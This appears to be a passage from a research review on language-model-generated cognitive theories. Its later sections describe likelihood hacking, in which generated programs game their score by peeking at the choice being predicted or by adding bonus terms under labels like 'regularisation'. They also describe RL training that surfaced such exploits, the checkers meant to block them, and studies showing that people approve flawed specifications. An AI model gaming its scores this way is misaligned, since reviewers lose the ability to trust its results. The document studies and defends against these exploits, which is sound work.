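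Another way to keep a theory small is to use a very small neural network. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks with one to four hidden units often predict choices better than classical theories. With so few units, a researcher can plot how each one changes from trial to trial, but still has to work out what it represents.

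### GeCCo and the comparison with Centaur

DataDIVER's searches ran for 100,000 steps each. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from about 30 programs per run. Its system, GeCCo, gives a language model a description of the experiment, some participants' data and a template, and asks for three different theories written as programs. Software fits these programs to other participants' choices. GeCCo then gives the language model the best program so far and asks for new ones, for a total of ten rounds. A run can use any of three open models with about 70 billion weights, and each type of experiment took at most eight hours.

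The researchers scored the programs by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. BIC is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for each fitted constant, equal to the natural logarithm of the number of choices. GES uses the same penalty for causal graphs, but here the scale is doubled. The researchers also compared the programs with Centaur, which they treated as an estimate of the most that any theory could explain. The last two columns give the average negative log-likelihood per participant.

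| Task | Published theory, BIC | GeCCo, BIC | Centaur, nats | GeCCo, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions from ratings | 52.0 | 39.4 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Learning from reward | 85.2 | 78.0 | 53.6 | 26.2 |
| Planning | 437.4 | 432.5 | 206.0 | 214.1 |
| Working memory | 275.2 | 267.3 | 127.4 | 120.7 |

The improvement on the planning task was not statistically significant. GeCCo's lead was clearest on the decision task, where its program weighed the ratings with one constant instead of the published theory's four. With 100 choices per person, that difference alone would lower the BIC by about 14, which is more than the whole lead. GeCCo's program may therefore be simpler than the published theory but no more accurate.

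Rmus and colleagues conclude that their programs capture most of the explainable variance in people's behavior, but the comparison with Centaur only weakly supports this. Centaur can't be the limit of what is explainable if short programs beat it, and its score on the learning task was twice as bad as GeCCo's. The programs also had an advantage because the researchers fitted the constants in them to the participants being scored, while Centaur had to infer what each person was like from earlier choices.

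The planning result suggests how much it matters to fit constants to each person. In the two-step task with flying carpets, Centaur had clearly beaten a handwritten theory that used one set of constants for everyone. GeCCo's program came within 4 percent of Centaur's score. But when the researchers fitted the handwritten theory to each person, its BIC was almost the same as that of GeCCo's program, so it must have come about as close to Centaur. Most of the gap seems to have closed because of the individual constants, not because a machine had written a better theory.

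The researchers also tested GeCCo on simulated players whose decision rules they knew. It recovered the rules for several of them. For players with a built-in tendency to repeat their last choice, however, it proposed that the values of options fade with time. The two mechanisms produce similar behavior, so a program can be readable and predict choices accurately but still contain the wrong mechanism.

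### Two theories of planning with the same score

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, which evolves programs as CogFunSearch does but checks them more strictly. Each run generates 200 candidates. DisCo fits the constants to the first half of each person's trials and calculates the BIC on the second half. The table gives average scores over five runs for participants whose data the search never used.

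| Task | Handwritten theory | DisCo, starting from that theory | DisCo, starting from almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The planning data come from another version of the two-step task. The 34-point improvement is substantial, since it amounts to at least 17 nats over 100 rounds. But the handwritten theory was simplified to only three constants and left out the usual tendency to repeat a choice. DisCo's best program added fading values and a tendency to avoid a first choice that had just gone unrewarded. A fuller handwritten theory might have narrowed the difference. Kwon and colleagues did not test a neural network, so their results don't show how much of the gap between the handwritten theory and a neural network the programs closed.

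DisCo also started some runs from a theory in which people never plan and only repeat what has paid off. These runs averaged 221.2, the same as runs from the theory with planning, and the best program they produced still contained no planning. A psychologist could therefore conclude that people plan ahead in this game, or see no need to assume it, depending on which program they read.

In the programs with planning, one constant sets how much a person plans. Because this constant has a stated meaning, researchers can test it against evidence from outside the game. The constant was higher for people with higher IQ scores and lower for older people, as expected from earlier research, although the correlations were weak (about 0.12 to 0.19 for IQ and −0.19 to −0.23 for age).

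The memory result shows that a better score doesn't always mean a better theory. People saw a word and said whether it had appeared before. The handwritten theory has two constants, which determine the chance of saying yes to an old word and to a new one. The program that DisCo built from almost nothing also has two constants for these chances. Either theory can produce any pair of chances that the limits on its constants allow, so the 10-point difference must come from those limits or from the fitting, not from a new idea about memory.

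Readers can also find plain mistakes in the programs. For the planning task, the best program that started from almost nothing has a comment saying that it works by "incorporating state transitions explicitly." In the spaceship story, it should look up how good a planet is after the ship lands there. Instead, it uses the planet's number to pick from the list of values for the two aliens. A programmer would notice this quickly from the code, but not from the score. Runs from this start still beat the handwritten theory by 15 points on average.

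### Programs that read the answer

A program that has access to the whole session can also predict a choice by looking it up. This is a simple form of likelihood hacking. One of DisCo's candidates contained these lines:

```
Q_net[a1[t]] += optim
probs1[t] = softmax(beta, Q_net)
```

Here `a1[t]` is the person's choice on trial t. The first line adds a bonus to the value of that choice, and the second turns the values into probabilities. If two options have equal values, a bonus of 3 (with beta set to 1) gives the person's actual choice a probability of 95 percent, whichever option it was. The language model's comment called the bonus "optimism bias," which sounds like a psychological term.

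DisCo rejects such programs before it scores them. It applies four rules:

- The same input must always give the same output, so the program can't draw random numbers.
- The probability of a choice must not depend on what the person chose on that trial.
- Predictions must stay the same when DisCo scrambles the data from later trials.
- The program must not use negative positions in a list. In Python, position −1 is the last item, so a careless request for the choice before the first trial returns the final choice of the session.

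The instructions to the language model already forbade all of this. When Kwon and colleagues turned off the checks in the planning task, up to 17.8 percent of the accepted programs drew random numbers and up to 2.5 percent used the choice they were supposed to predict. None looked at future trials. In runs that started from the theory without planning, the average BIC fell from 221 to 199. When the researchers also turned off a step that removes redundant constants, the average fell to 158 and one run reached 37, a score that could be mistaken for a major discovery without the checks. But with both steps off, runs that started from the theory with planning averaged 225, slightly worse than before.

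Kwon and colleagues then ran GeCCo with a smaller language model than its designers had used, and applied similar checks to its programs. In each of the three tasks, two of GeCCo's five final programs were invalid. Of about 1,000 candidate programs for the planning task, 105 used the choice they were predicting as an input and 56 used future data. Another 42 calculated their own scores incorrectly, which was possible because GeCCo lets the language model write the scoring code. In DisCo, the scoring code is fixed and the language model cannot change it.

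Among the valid programs, which system did better depended on the scoring method. DisCo did better on all three tasks when the programs had to predict the second half of a session from the first. When the researchers fitted and scored the programs on whole sessions, DisCo and GeCCo tied on planning and learning. On memory, GeCCo did best with 76.9, followed by the handwritten theory with 83.5 and DisCo with 89.9.

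### Using a neural network to find a theory's mistakes

These searches give the language model a score, which doesn't show where a theory goes wrong. In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed a more direct method, scientific regret minimization, which uses a neural predictor to identify the mistakes that a better theory could have avoided.

Suppose a theory gives options A and B a 50 percent chance each on two different problems, and a person chooses A both times. The theory's error is 0.69 nats on each problem. Suppose a neural predictor also gave A 50 percent on the first problem, but gave it 90 percent on the second. The first choice may just be noise. On the second problem, the predictor's error was only 0.11 nats, so something in the problem or in the person's earlier choices made A predictable. This gives a researcher a reason to study the second problem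 and others like it, which the theory's errors alone would not have provided.

The method originally required enough data from one experiment to train a neural network. Binz and colleagues used Centaur instead of training a new network, which let them apply the method to a small study of product ratings, also used by GeCCo. In the study, people choose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, approve of each.

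A language model first proposed that people choose the product with more approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this rule into a formula, which explained people's choices better than the strategies in the original study but not as well as Centaur. They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert approved of it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula explained people's choices as well as Centaur did.

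GeCCo found a similar theory from scores alone. Its program multiplies each expert's approval by that expert's reliability and by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor from one expert to the next. Suppose four experts have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the best expert approves only of product A while the other three approve only of product B. With a factor of 1, there is no discount and B wins by 2.1 to 0.9. With a factor of 0.3, the three approvals for B are worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.027, or 0.32, and A wins. By varying this factor, the program can describe people who add up the evidence, people who trust the best expert, and people in between.

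In 2025, Binz and others automated the revisions, using Centaur to find the gaps in a theory and a language model to rewrite the theory to fill them. They report that the resulting theories predicted people's choices on the same kind of decision about as well as the noise in those choices allows.

This method can't reveal a pattern that the neural predictor also misses. It can also mislead researchers, because much of Centaur's lead over handwritten theories seems to come from using each person's earlier choices. Some of the flagged cases may therefore reflect habits rather than how people weigh the experts' opinions.

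### Larger problems

All these searches used short laboratory tasks in which people chose among two to four options or answered yes or no. The researchers decided what information each program would receive, usually just the past choices and rewards and one or two facts about the current trial. Rmus and colleagues expect images, language and theories with many constants to be harder for their method, and they have not tried it on everyday behavior.

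Each program also covers only one experiment. Kasenberg and colleagues found quite different programs for their five datasets, even though all five involved learning from reward. Centaur covers 160 experiments with one set of weights. To do the same with programs, researchers would need either a new search for each experiment or a program general enough to identify the relevant facts in each one.

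## Programs for open-ended human reasoning

A system can write a new program for every situation instead of searching for one program per experiment. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built such a system for short stories about sports. They start from the theory that a person faced with an unfamiliar question picks out the few facts that matter, builds a small mental model from them, and reasons within that model. In their system, the Model Synthesis Architecture, a language model writes the mental model as a probabilistic program, and Bayesian inference on the program gives the judgment. The system matched people's judgments better than the same language model did alone.

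### From a story to a program

In one story, Peyton, Avery, Blake and Casey play tug-of-war in changing pairs. Peyton and Avery lose to Blake and Casey, then Peyton and Blake lose to Avery and Casey, then Peyton and Casey lose to Avery and Blake. The reader has to answer three questions about how Peyton, Avery and Blake would rank in strength among 100 random athletes, three about how much effort each put into the second match, and two about who would win new matches that include a newcomer, Gale.

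The system answers in four steps:

1. The language model translates each result and question into code. The first result becomes `lost({team1: ['peyton', 'avery'], team2: ['blake', 'casey'], match: 1})`, although no code yet defines what `lost` means.
2. The language model writes down, in plain English, background knowledge that the story leaves out, such as that stronger athletes probably try harder. It also lists which variables depend on which, as in a causal graph. It does this eight times, scores the versions, and keeps the best.
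3. The language model turns the chosen version into a complete program that defines `lost` and every other variable.
4. Software runs the program many times and discards every run whose match results differ from the story. The remaining runs give the answers.

A much simplified program, with invented numbers, would contain these lines:

```
strength[athlete] = 2 if sample(Coin(0.5)) else 1
effort[athlete, match] = 1 if sample(Coin(0.8)) else 0.5
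pull[team, match] = sum(strength[a] * effort[a, match] for a in team)
```

The team with the stronger pull wins, and a coin toss decides ties. About 12 percent of runs produce all three results in the story. Peyton is strong in only 10 percent of those runs. Avery, Blake and Casey each won twice, and each is strong in 72 percent of them.

The same runs give the answers to the questions about effort. The chance that Peyton made only half an effort in the second match rises from 20 to 27 percent. For Blake, who lost alongside Peyton, it rises to 31 percent, because Blake is probably stronger and a half effort from Blake would have weakened the team more. For Avery, who won, it falls to 11 percent. If Peyton and Avery then play Blake and Gale, the program gives Blake and Gale a 63 percent chance of winning. All eight answers are consistent with one another because they come from the same runs.

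The programs in the study make more detailed assumptions. In one for canoe racing, the language model itself set the chance of a low effort at 80 percent for weak athletes, 20 percent for average ones and 5 percent for strong ones.

### Details that nobody planned for

Other participants acted as sports commentators and added new facts to some of the stories. One wrote that Kay had strained a shoulder muscle in the first match, which limited how hard Kay could pull afterward. A fixed tug-of-war program has no variable for injuries. The language model added one, with a 5 percent chance of injury in each match, and multiplied an injured athlete's pull by 0.7.

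The language model's code sometimes changed the meaning of a new detail. When a commentator described Quinn as a newcomer to canoe racing, the model wrote background text in which an inexperienced racer makes less effort and is "probably" less strong. But its code defined an inexperienced racer as one whose strength and effort both fall below a threshold. When the program is given that Quinn is inexperienced, it therefore discards every run in which Quinn is strong, treating as certain what the text called probable. A reader can see this in the code, but the system can't detect it because it accepts the first program that runs and produces answers.

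Adding details also takes more computation. In the simplified program, getting 1,000 usable runs takes about 8,400 attempts, or nearly 170,000 if the story also reports an event with a 5 percent chance. Wong and colleagues settled for half as many usable runs in the experiment with commentary.

### How closely the programs matched people

The first two experiments used 18 stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first, 78 people read a full description of how strength and effort (or shooting accuracy, in the biathlon) affect the results. In the second, 80 people read only a brief description and had to fill in the rest. In the third experiment, 20 people judged nine stories with added commentary. For each question, participants clicked five times on a scale to show how uncertain they were. The system simulated ten participants per story, each with its own program.

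Wong and colleagues did not tune the language model on people's judgments, so the programs predicted answers the system had never seen. To see how good a fit was possible, the researchers split the participants into two halves and compared their answers. The programs' fit to people generally fell within the range of fits between the halves. But that range was wide because people's answers varied a lot, so a program could fall within it and still be a flawed theory. In the first two experiments, programs the researchers wrote by hand fitted people's answers about as well as the generated ones.

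The language model tested alone was an instruction-trained version of the Llama model that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. It either answered directly or reasoned in words first. With either method, it did about as well as the programs on the biathlon but generally worse on canoe racing, and the gap was widest on the stories with commentary.

Part of the difference came from surprising results. In one canoe story, teams with athlete A usually beat teams with athlete C but lost once. People judged C to be weaker than average. The language model rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would win the next race against A's. A program's estimate has to account for all the results, and a temporary lack of effort easily explains the one upset. But the programs' answers were more spread out than people's, which tended to cluster around a few values.

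The commentary experiment was only partly open-ended. The researchers kept nine of the 81 comments that commentators wrote. They required each comment to be one sentence about a single athlete and a single event or fact, which excluded comments about rain, for example. The study therefore shows that the system can add one variable to a familiar kind of story, but not that it can reason about anything a person might bring up.

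### Was it the program that helped?

Wong and colleagues treat the version that reasoned in words as an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. This version never wrote or ran a program, and it fitted people's judgments less well than the full system did. But the full system's prompts also included worked examples for other sports, with background knowledge and code, while the language model alone received only the instructions that people saw. Some of the full system's advantage may have come from those examples.

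The researchers did not test the separate steps systematically. They report informally that working in stages gave the best results, and that listing the dependencies first made the code match the background text more closely. They expect newer reasoning models to do better on their own but also to write better programs, so either approach could do better with today's models.

The examples also had drawbacks. The language model often copied their structure, so the ten programs it wrote for a story were too similar, and it struggled to invent new building blocks. At first it couldn't represent facts such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4," and the researchers had to give it code for before, during and after. The system was meant to handle any situation, but it still needed people to anticipate change over time, one of the most common features of stories.

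Each program is readable, but it's a theory of only one story. The theory that covers all the stories includes the language model, which determines which facts matter and how they affect each other, so a person can't tell what a program will contain until it has been written.

### Working backward from wrong answers

The sports questions ask for a number on a scale. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that could explain more complex answers, namely the grids of colored cells that people draw to solve puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). A puzzle usually has two to five example pairs, each showing a grid before and after a hidden rule has changed it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

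More than 1,700 people had attempted 800 of these puzzles. LeGris and colleagues studied the wrong answers, since one can infer little from a right answer about how the person reached it. In one puzzle, the rule is to color every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. Some people instead colored the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

Their method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, starts with a correct program for the puzzle. The programs use a language of 160 operations for grids, such as rotating a grid or recoloring a shape. A language model receives the puzzle, the correct program and one person's wrong answer, and proposes edits that might turn the correct program into the rule the person used. For the puzzle above, the change looks roughly like this:

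```
correct:   target = least_common(shapes)
edited:    target = rightmost(shapes)
```

The language model makes fifteen attempts per answer. It can edit up to two lines in five of them, up to four in another five, and up to eight in the last five. It can replace lines but not add any. Software runs each edited program on the new grid and keeps the program only if it reproduces the person's answer. In grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ, because people sometimes click on the wrong cell.

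The table shows results for two sets of puzzles. A person wrote the correct programs for the training puzzles, and a language model wrote those for the evaluation puzzles.

| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers studied | 3,485 | 3,917 | 7,402 |
| Reproduced, allowing two cells to differ | 52.5% | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| Reproduced exactly | 45.9% | 39.9% | 42.7% |
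| Reproduced by trying every one-line edit | 25.8% | – | – |

The last row comes from a search that used no language model and tried more than 16 million one-line edits to the 400 training programs. It took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores and reproduced about half as many answers. Trying every pair of edits would produce about 870 million candidates per puzzle and take nearly four decades at the same speed. The language model found 89 percent of the matching programs that the one-line search found, along with many that needed several edits.

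### The half without a program

The method reproduced 3,636 of the 7,402 wrong answers left after LeGris and colleagues filtered the data, or 38 percent of the original 9,449. They had removed 1,699 answers that were blank, copied a grid already on the screen, or differed from the right answer by at most two cells. They also left out 348 answers to puzzles for which they had no correct program. The filter removed answers that would have revealed little about how people reason, but it didn't necessarily make the test easier, since a very short program can copy a grid.

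About half of the remaining answers still have no program. A poor search is probably not the main reason, because the method found a matching program within three edits for 147 of 148 errors that the researchers created by altering correct programs. Some of the unmatched answers may need more edits than the method allowed, or extra lines, which it could not add. A broader search would help with those. Others may follow no consistent rule, in which case no program of this kind would be a good theory of them.

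For the answers it did reproduce, the method found a median of two programs per distinct error, and as many as twelve. The researchers knew the true program for each of the 148 artificial errors, and the method found that exact program only 62 to 65 percent of the time. In one case, an isolated cell should have grown into a square of a new color, but the center kept its old color. Two different mistakes could produce the same grid. The program may have recolored only the cells around the center, or it may never have filled in the square.

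LeGris and colleagues do not yet weight the competing programs. Weighting them would require a prior, as in the coin example, and one wrong grid may not be enough evidence to outweigh it. The programs are also deterministic. Each gives its own answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0, so two programs that reproduce the same answer fit it equally well.

### Reproducing an answer and predicting one

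The method depends on showing the language model the person's answer before it writes the program, so 49.1 percent does not measure predictive accuracy. Using the answer is reasonable for explaining a mistake after the fact, but in the search for theories of planning, DisCo rejected any program that used the choice it was supposed to predict. The limit on edits still stops a program from storing a large grid, much as a length penalty stops a program from memorizing coin tosses.

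The researchers don't report how often the method finds a program for a plausible wrong grid that no person drew, which would be useful to know. They did apply the method to two language models' mistakes on the training puzzles, and reproduced 51.5 to 62.8 percent of them, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. So human mistakes are not the only ones that edited programs can reproduce. But given one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle, simple classifiers could tell from the edits which was which 65 to 69 percent of the time.

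A test of prediction would use a new grid. Suppose one program colors the rightmost shape red and another colors the shape nearest the top right corner red, and both reproduce someone's answer. If the same person received a grid in which these were different shapes, the two programs would predict different answers, and at least one would be wrong. LeGris and colleagues report no predictions of new answers.

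Predicting a person's first answer to a puzzle would be much harder. After the exhaustive search discarded edits that failed to run, about 23,600 programs remained per puzzle. A theory that gave them equal weight would assign a probability of 1 in 23,600 to an answer that only one of them produced, a surprise of about 10 nats. It would also assign zero probability to 74 percent of people's wrong answers. A useful theory would have to assign more probability to likelier mistakes and leave some for answers that no program produces.

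For 20.9 percent of the reproduced answers, the program fitted some of the puzzle's examples but not all. Of these partial fits, 36 percent covered the first example or the first few, and 16 percent covered the last example or the last few. People may have settled on a rule early and stopped checking. But LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers may put simple examples first, which would produce the same pattern.

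They also found that programs for wrong answers were 19.1 percent shorter than the correct programs on the training puzzles. When they asked for programs that gave the right answer, those were only 5.2 percent shorter. They take this as a sign that people oversimplify. However, only programs for the right answer have to keep most of the original steps. Since the method can remove lines but never add them, even random mistakes might look like simplifications. Comparing people's errors with wrong answers from the exhaustive search would show how much of the difference comes from the way people reason.

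Any such theory would also need a correct program to edit. A language model wrote correct programs for 361 of the 392 evaluation puzzles that had wrong answers to explain. It could check its programs because every ARC puzzle has a right answer, but the tug-of-war questions have no right answer because Peyton's actual strength is never given in the story.

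## Programs written to score well, and what checkers and readers catch

When there is no right answer to check a program against, a search has to rely on the program's score, the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. But a program can raise its score without predicting better by outputting numbers that aren't valid probabilities. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, call this likelihood hacking. They trained a language model to write high-scoring programs, found that a small share of the programs hacked the score this way, and designed a programming language that prevents it. A program in that language can still encode a false theory, and experiments suggest that people often approve incorrect formal statements.

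### Two outcomes with a total probability of three

A program for one toss of a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Its score is log 0.5, or −0.69 nats. Most probabilistic programming languages have a command that adds any number to the score. If the program adds log 3, or 1.10 nats, each 0.5 becomes 1.5 and the score rises to 0.41. The two values are no longer probabilities, since they add up to 3, and the program predicts no better than before because it still gives heads and tails equal weight.

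A program is proper if the probabilities it gives to all possible data add up to 1. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as any failure of this condition:

Σ Z(y) ≠ 1

Here Z(y) is the marginal likelihood the program reports for data y, and the sum covers every y that could have occurred. (For continuous measurements, an integral replaces the sum.)

Programs can break the condition in other ways. A program that never scores the toss gives both outcomes a weight of 1, for a total of 2. In the search for theories of planning, the program that gave a 95 percent probability to whichever option the person had chosen has a total of 1.9.

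Being improper lowers some programs' scores. Scoring the same fair coin toss twice gives each outcome 0.25, so the total is 0.5 and the score falls. With continuous measurements, however, double counting can raise the score, because a probability density can be greater than 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak, so counting a measurement there twice gives about 16.

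The command that adds to the score has legitimate uses, such as defining a distribution that the language lacks. A constant bonus doesn't change an estimate of the coin's bias, because it raises the score of every possible bias equally, but it does distort comparisons between programs. After nine heads in ten tosses, for example, adding log 10 to the fair-coin program's score would put it ahead of the unknown-bias program.

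A prior that favors short programs does little to prevent this. Changing a bonus from 10 nats to 1,000,000 takes only five more characters.

### Training a model on its programs' scores

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion weights, to write PyMC programs. For each set of three coin tosses, the model wrote 160 programs, and each program's reward was its score on those tosses. Reinforcement learning then made the programs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

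Under this method, a single improper program can have a large effect. Suppose 159 programs score −2 and one scores 20, the highest reward the researchers allowed. The average is −1.86, so training pushes the model toward the high-scoring program with a strength of 21.9 and away from each of the others with a strength of 0.14.

Three tosses have eight possible results, so the researchers could test a program by checking whether its probabilities for all eight added up to 1. They did this every five training steps for 5 to 10 programs. In each of the two runs, one of the eight programs they checked at step 5 was improper. No proper program can score above zero on coin tosses, since that would require a probability above 1, but some programs in these runs scored between 7 and 20.

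| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs that add a term to the score | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs that score above zero | 64 (0.4%) | 42 (0.2%) |

Improper programs were therefore rare. The third row overstates the problem if some of the added terms were harmless. The last row understates it, because a small bonus can leave the score below zero. A wider audit of 961 programs from six runs without safeguards found 11 improper ones (1.1 percent).

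It's less clear how much of this came from the training. A rough automatic classifier flagged such exploits in 0.8 percent of the programs written by seven untrained models. But Qwen3-4B was not one of the seven, and one of its exploits appeared at step 0, presumably before training had changed the model. The instructions also listed the command for adding to the score as a feature the model could use.

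In a longer experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to write programs for fitting a straight line. Its most extreme program scored 1,842, compared with an average of about −3, because it added its squared errors to the score, so worse predictions raised its score. Over 200 steps, the share of groups containing improper programs did not clearly rise, even though one of the model's prompts described an unnormalized score as a "high-score pattern" and showed an example that counted the data twice. The model settled on a small set of correct programs.

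The labels on some of these terms would reassure a reader. One program for the coin tosses contained this line, slightly simplified:

```
Potential('regularisation', -10 * log(abs(p - 0.5) + 0.000001))
```

`Potential` is PyMC's command for adding to the score, and `p` is the coin's chance of landing heads. Regularization normally means discouraging extreme values, and this term does favor values of `p` near 0.5. But it also adds at least 6.9 nats for every value of `p`, which multiplies the probability of any data by at least about 1,000. Other programs called such terms "bias_prior" or "smoothness." The model may have reused familiar words from ordinary statistical code, so the labels don't show that it was trying to deceive anyone.

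### Three rules that keep a program proper

To rule out likelihood hacking, Karwowski and colleagues restrict the language in three ways:

- The program must score each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else until it has done so.
- The program can't add arbitrary terms to the score.
- The program can score data only with proper distributions. It can average two distributions, but it can't add them together, since two fair coins added together would give heads and tails a probability of 1 each.

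This program for two tosses follows the rules:

```
observe(Coin(0.5), first)
observe(Coin(0.8 if first == heads else 0.2), second)
```

It gives two heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, heads then tails 0.1, tails then heads 0.1, and two tails 0.4. These must add up to 1, because the probabilities for the second toss add up to 1 whatever the first toss was, and the probabilities for the first toss are 0.5 and 0.5.

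The proof extends this argument to longer programs. Each data point contributes one factor, which adds up to 1 over the data point's possible values, given everything the program has already used. Hidden quantities don't change the result, because an average of totals that all equal 1 is also 1. If a program branches, both branches must score the same data, so the program can't skip an observation that would lower its score.

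With these rules in place, the score again measures how well a program predicts. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a program that gives heads a probability of 0.7 averages −0.61 nats per toss on new data, and no proper program can do better. The improper fair-coin program from earlier averages 0.41, so a search that allowed it would choose it over the correct theory.

### What the checkers caught

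Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers based on these rules. SafePyMC examines a PyMC model before any calculation and rejects it if it adds terms to the score, uses a custom density or fails to score the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the one ordinary program, but one program is too few to show how often it would reject good ones. The 20 exploits came from the highest-scoring programs and mostly used the same command, so other kinds might get through. The researchers say SafePyMC can never be complete because Python lets a program alter almost any object while it runs.

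SafeStan is a stricter checker for programs in Stan, another widely used probabilistic language, where a program's text determines more of what it can do. The researchers tried a lightweight version during 12 steps of training, after translating the model's PyMC programs into Stan. It penalized eight of 4,800 programs, and five of those eight had only mentioned the forbidden command in a comment.

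Karwowski and colleagues claim in their conference proceedings abstract that SafeStan "suppresses LH [likelihood hacking] under optimisation pressure." The evidence is weak. An audit of 218 programs from training with SafeStan found no improper ones, but a sample of that size would contain none about 8 percent of the time even at the 1.1 percent rate of the runs without safeguards. The checker also had few programs to catch. If 4 percent of the programs in training had added terms to the score, as in the two main runs, it would have had about 180 to penalize.

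The researchers also used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, as a judge. It flagged 5 of 9,203 programs, and an audit of 420 programs from training with the judge found no improper ones. Neither test shows what would happen in a long training run if the model being trained kept finding new exploits.

### Models that the rules exclude

The rules reject some programs that are already proper. Swapping the two `observe` lines in the example above would leave every probability the same, but the program would then use the first toss before scoring it, so SafeStan would reject the program until someone swapped the lines back.

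To see how often this matters, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, conference talks and online collections. They used a language model to translate each one into SafeStan, then ran the translations it labeled faithful to confirm that the results matched the originals. The checker could accept 315 models unchanged and another 406 after minor rewriting, or 62 percent in total. The share ranged from 49 percent in one collection to 88 percent in another.

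The researchers project that two changes would raise the total to 79.5 percent. A built-in command for mixtures of distributions would allow 40 more models. Another 164 use an improper prior, one spread evenly over an infinite range, and would need a wide but finite prior instead.

Replacing the prior affects comparisons between theories, because if the data determine a quantity precisely, making its prior ten times as wide lowers the marginal likelihood about tenfold. But before the change, these models had no valid marginal likelihood, so nobody could have used it to compare them with other theories.

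The remaining 238 models include important scientific methods. Some estimate animal populations from repeated captures, and others analyze survival times when a study ends before every patient has died. Their authors often average over hidden states by hand and add the result to the score, which SafeStan forbids. Adding built-in commands could let SafeStan accept some of these models, but people would have to write and verify each command.

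### A proper program can still be wrong

The fair-coin program is proper even if the coin has two heads, and so is the theory in which a sprinkler causes rain. A program that memorizes the tosses it has seen is also proper. Scoring it on new tosses would reveal the memorization, which is why the formal setup requires new data, but the coin experiment rewarded scores on the tosses the model had been given.

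SafeStan also depends on people to declare which inputs are data to predict and which are background information, such as a patient's age. An example in the instructions for the compatibility study shows how this could go wrong. A model calculates the average of its data before scoring them, which SafeStan forbids. The instructions suggest supplying a second copy of the data as background information and averaging that instead. This is harmless in the example because nothing uses the average, but another program could use such a copy to predict the data perfectly and still pass. Someone therefore has to inspect the inputs as well as the program.

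The guarantee also doesn't cover numerical errors. A computer has to estimate most marginal likelihoods, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that a program could exploit failures in the estimation.

The rules also don't limit how many fitted numbers a program contains. If a neural network with a million weights supplies the 0.8 in the two-toss program, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the program passes, along with any hidden agenda in the weights. The format relies on readers to judge whether a theory is true and what else it contains.

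### People approve rules that fail

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can check formal rules for a robot's behavior. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements such as "stay out of the red squares at all times" and "reach the flag within 20 steps." The researchers had found 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret such rules, but none had tested the claim on people.

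The 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them. Each person judged 30 cases after instruction and practice, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a $5 payment.

Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored about 33 percent, but approving every rule set would have scored about 50 percent, because half of them were valid.

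Participants usually judged valid rules correctly but usually misjudged rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. For example, the rules might require blue to reach the flag and avoid the red team, but not to carry the flag home. A reader will probably picture a sensible player who takes it home, although a player who stops at the flag has followed every rule.

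The 13 participants who already knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred rules written in English to formulas, but neither English nor a decision tree made them significantly more accurate.

The experiment may underestimate what trained reviewers could do, because the game was new to everyone and formal-methods experts don't usually check rules by hand. It also didn't involve probabilities, but checking whether a theory is safe by reading it poses a similar problem. A guardrail might approve an action because a theory makes harm look improbable. To catch this, a reviewer would have to consider every situation the theory allows, including ones that don't come to mind.

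### Reading what a machine wrote

More recent studies have examined statements written by language models. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 people read a function and a logical statement about what it does, then judged whether the statement was accurate. The title gives the main conclusion. This task is closer to reading a theory than the flag game is, because participants could see the code and only had to decide whether a description matched it.

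People do find faults when asked for comments. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants reviewed specifications that language models had written from food-safety regulations. They left 105 comments, of which 64 pointed out possible problems, and every participant found at least three. The count doesn't show how many problems they missed.

Favorable ratings are weaker evidence. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports a user study in which 17 people rated specifications for 14 functions and gave good marks to those from the paper's own system. But the participants in the flag game also tended to approve what they read, so high marks could reflect either good specifications or lenient readers. To distinguish the two, a study needs to include specifications with known errors.

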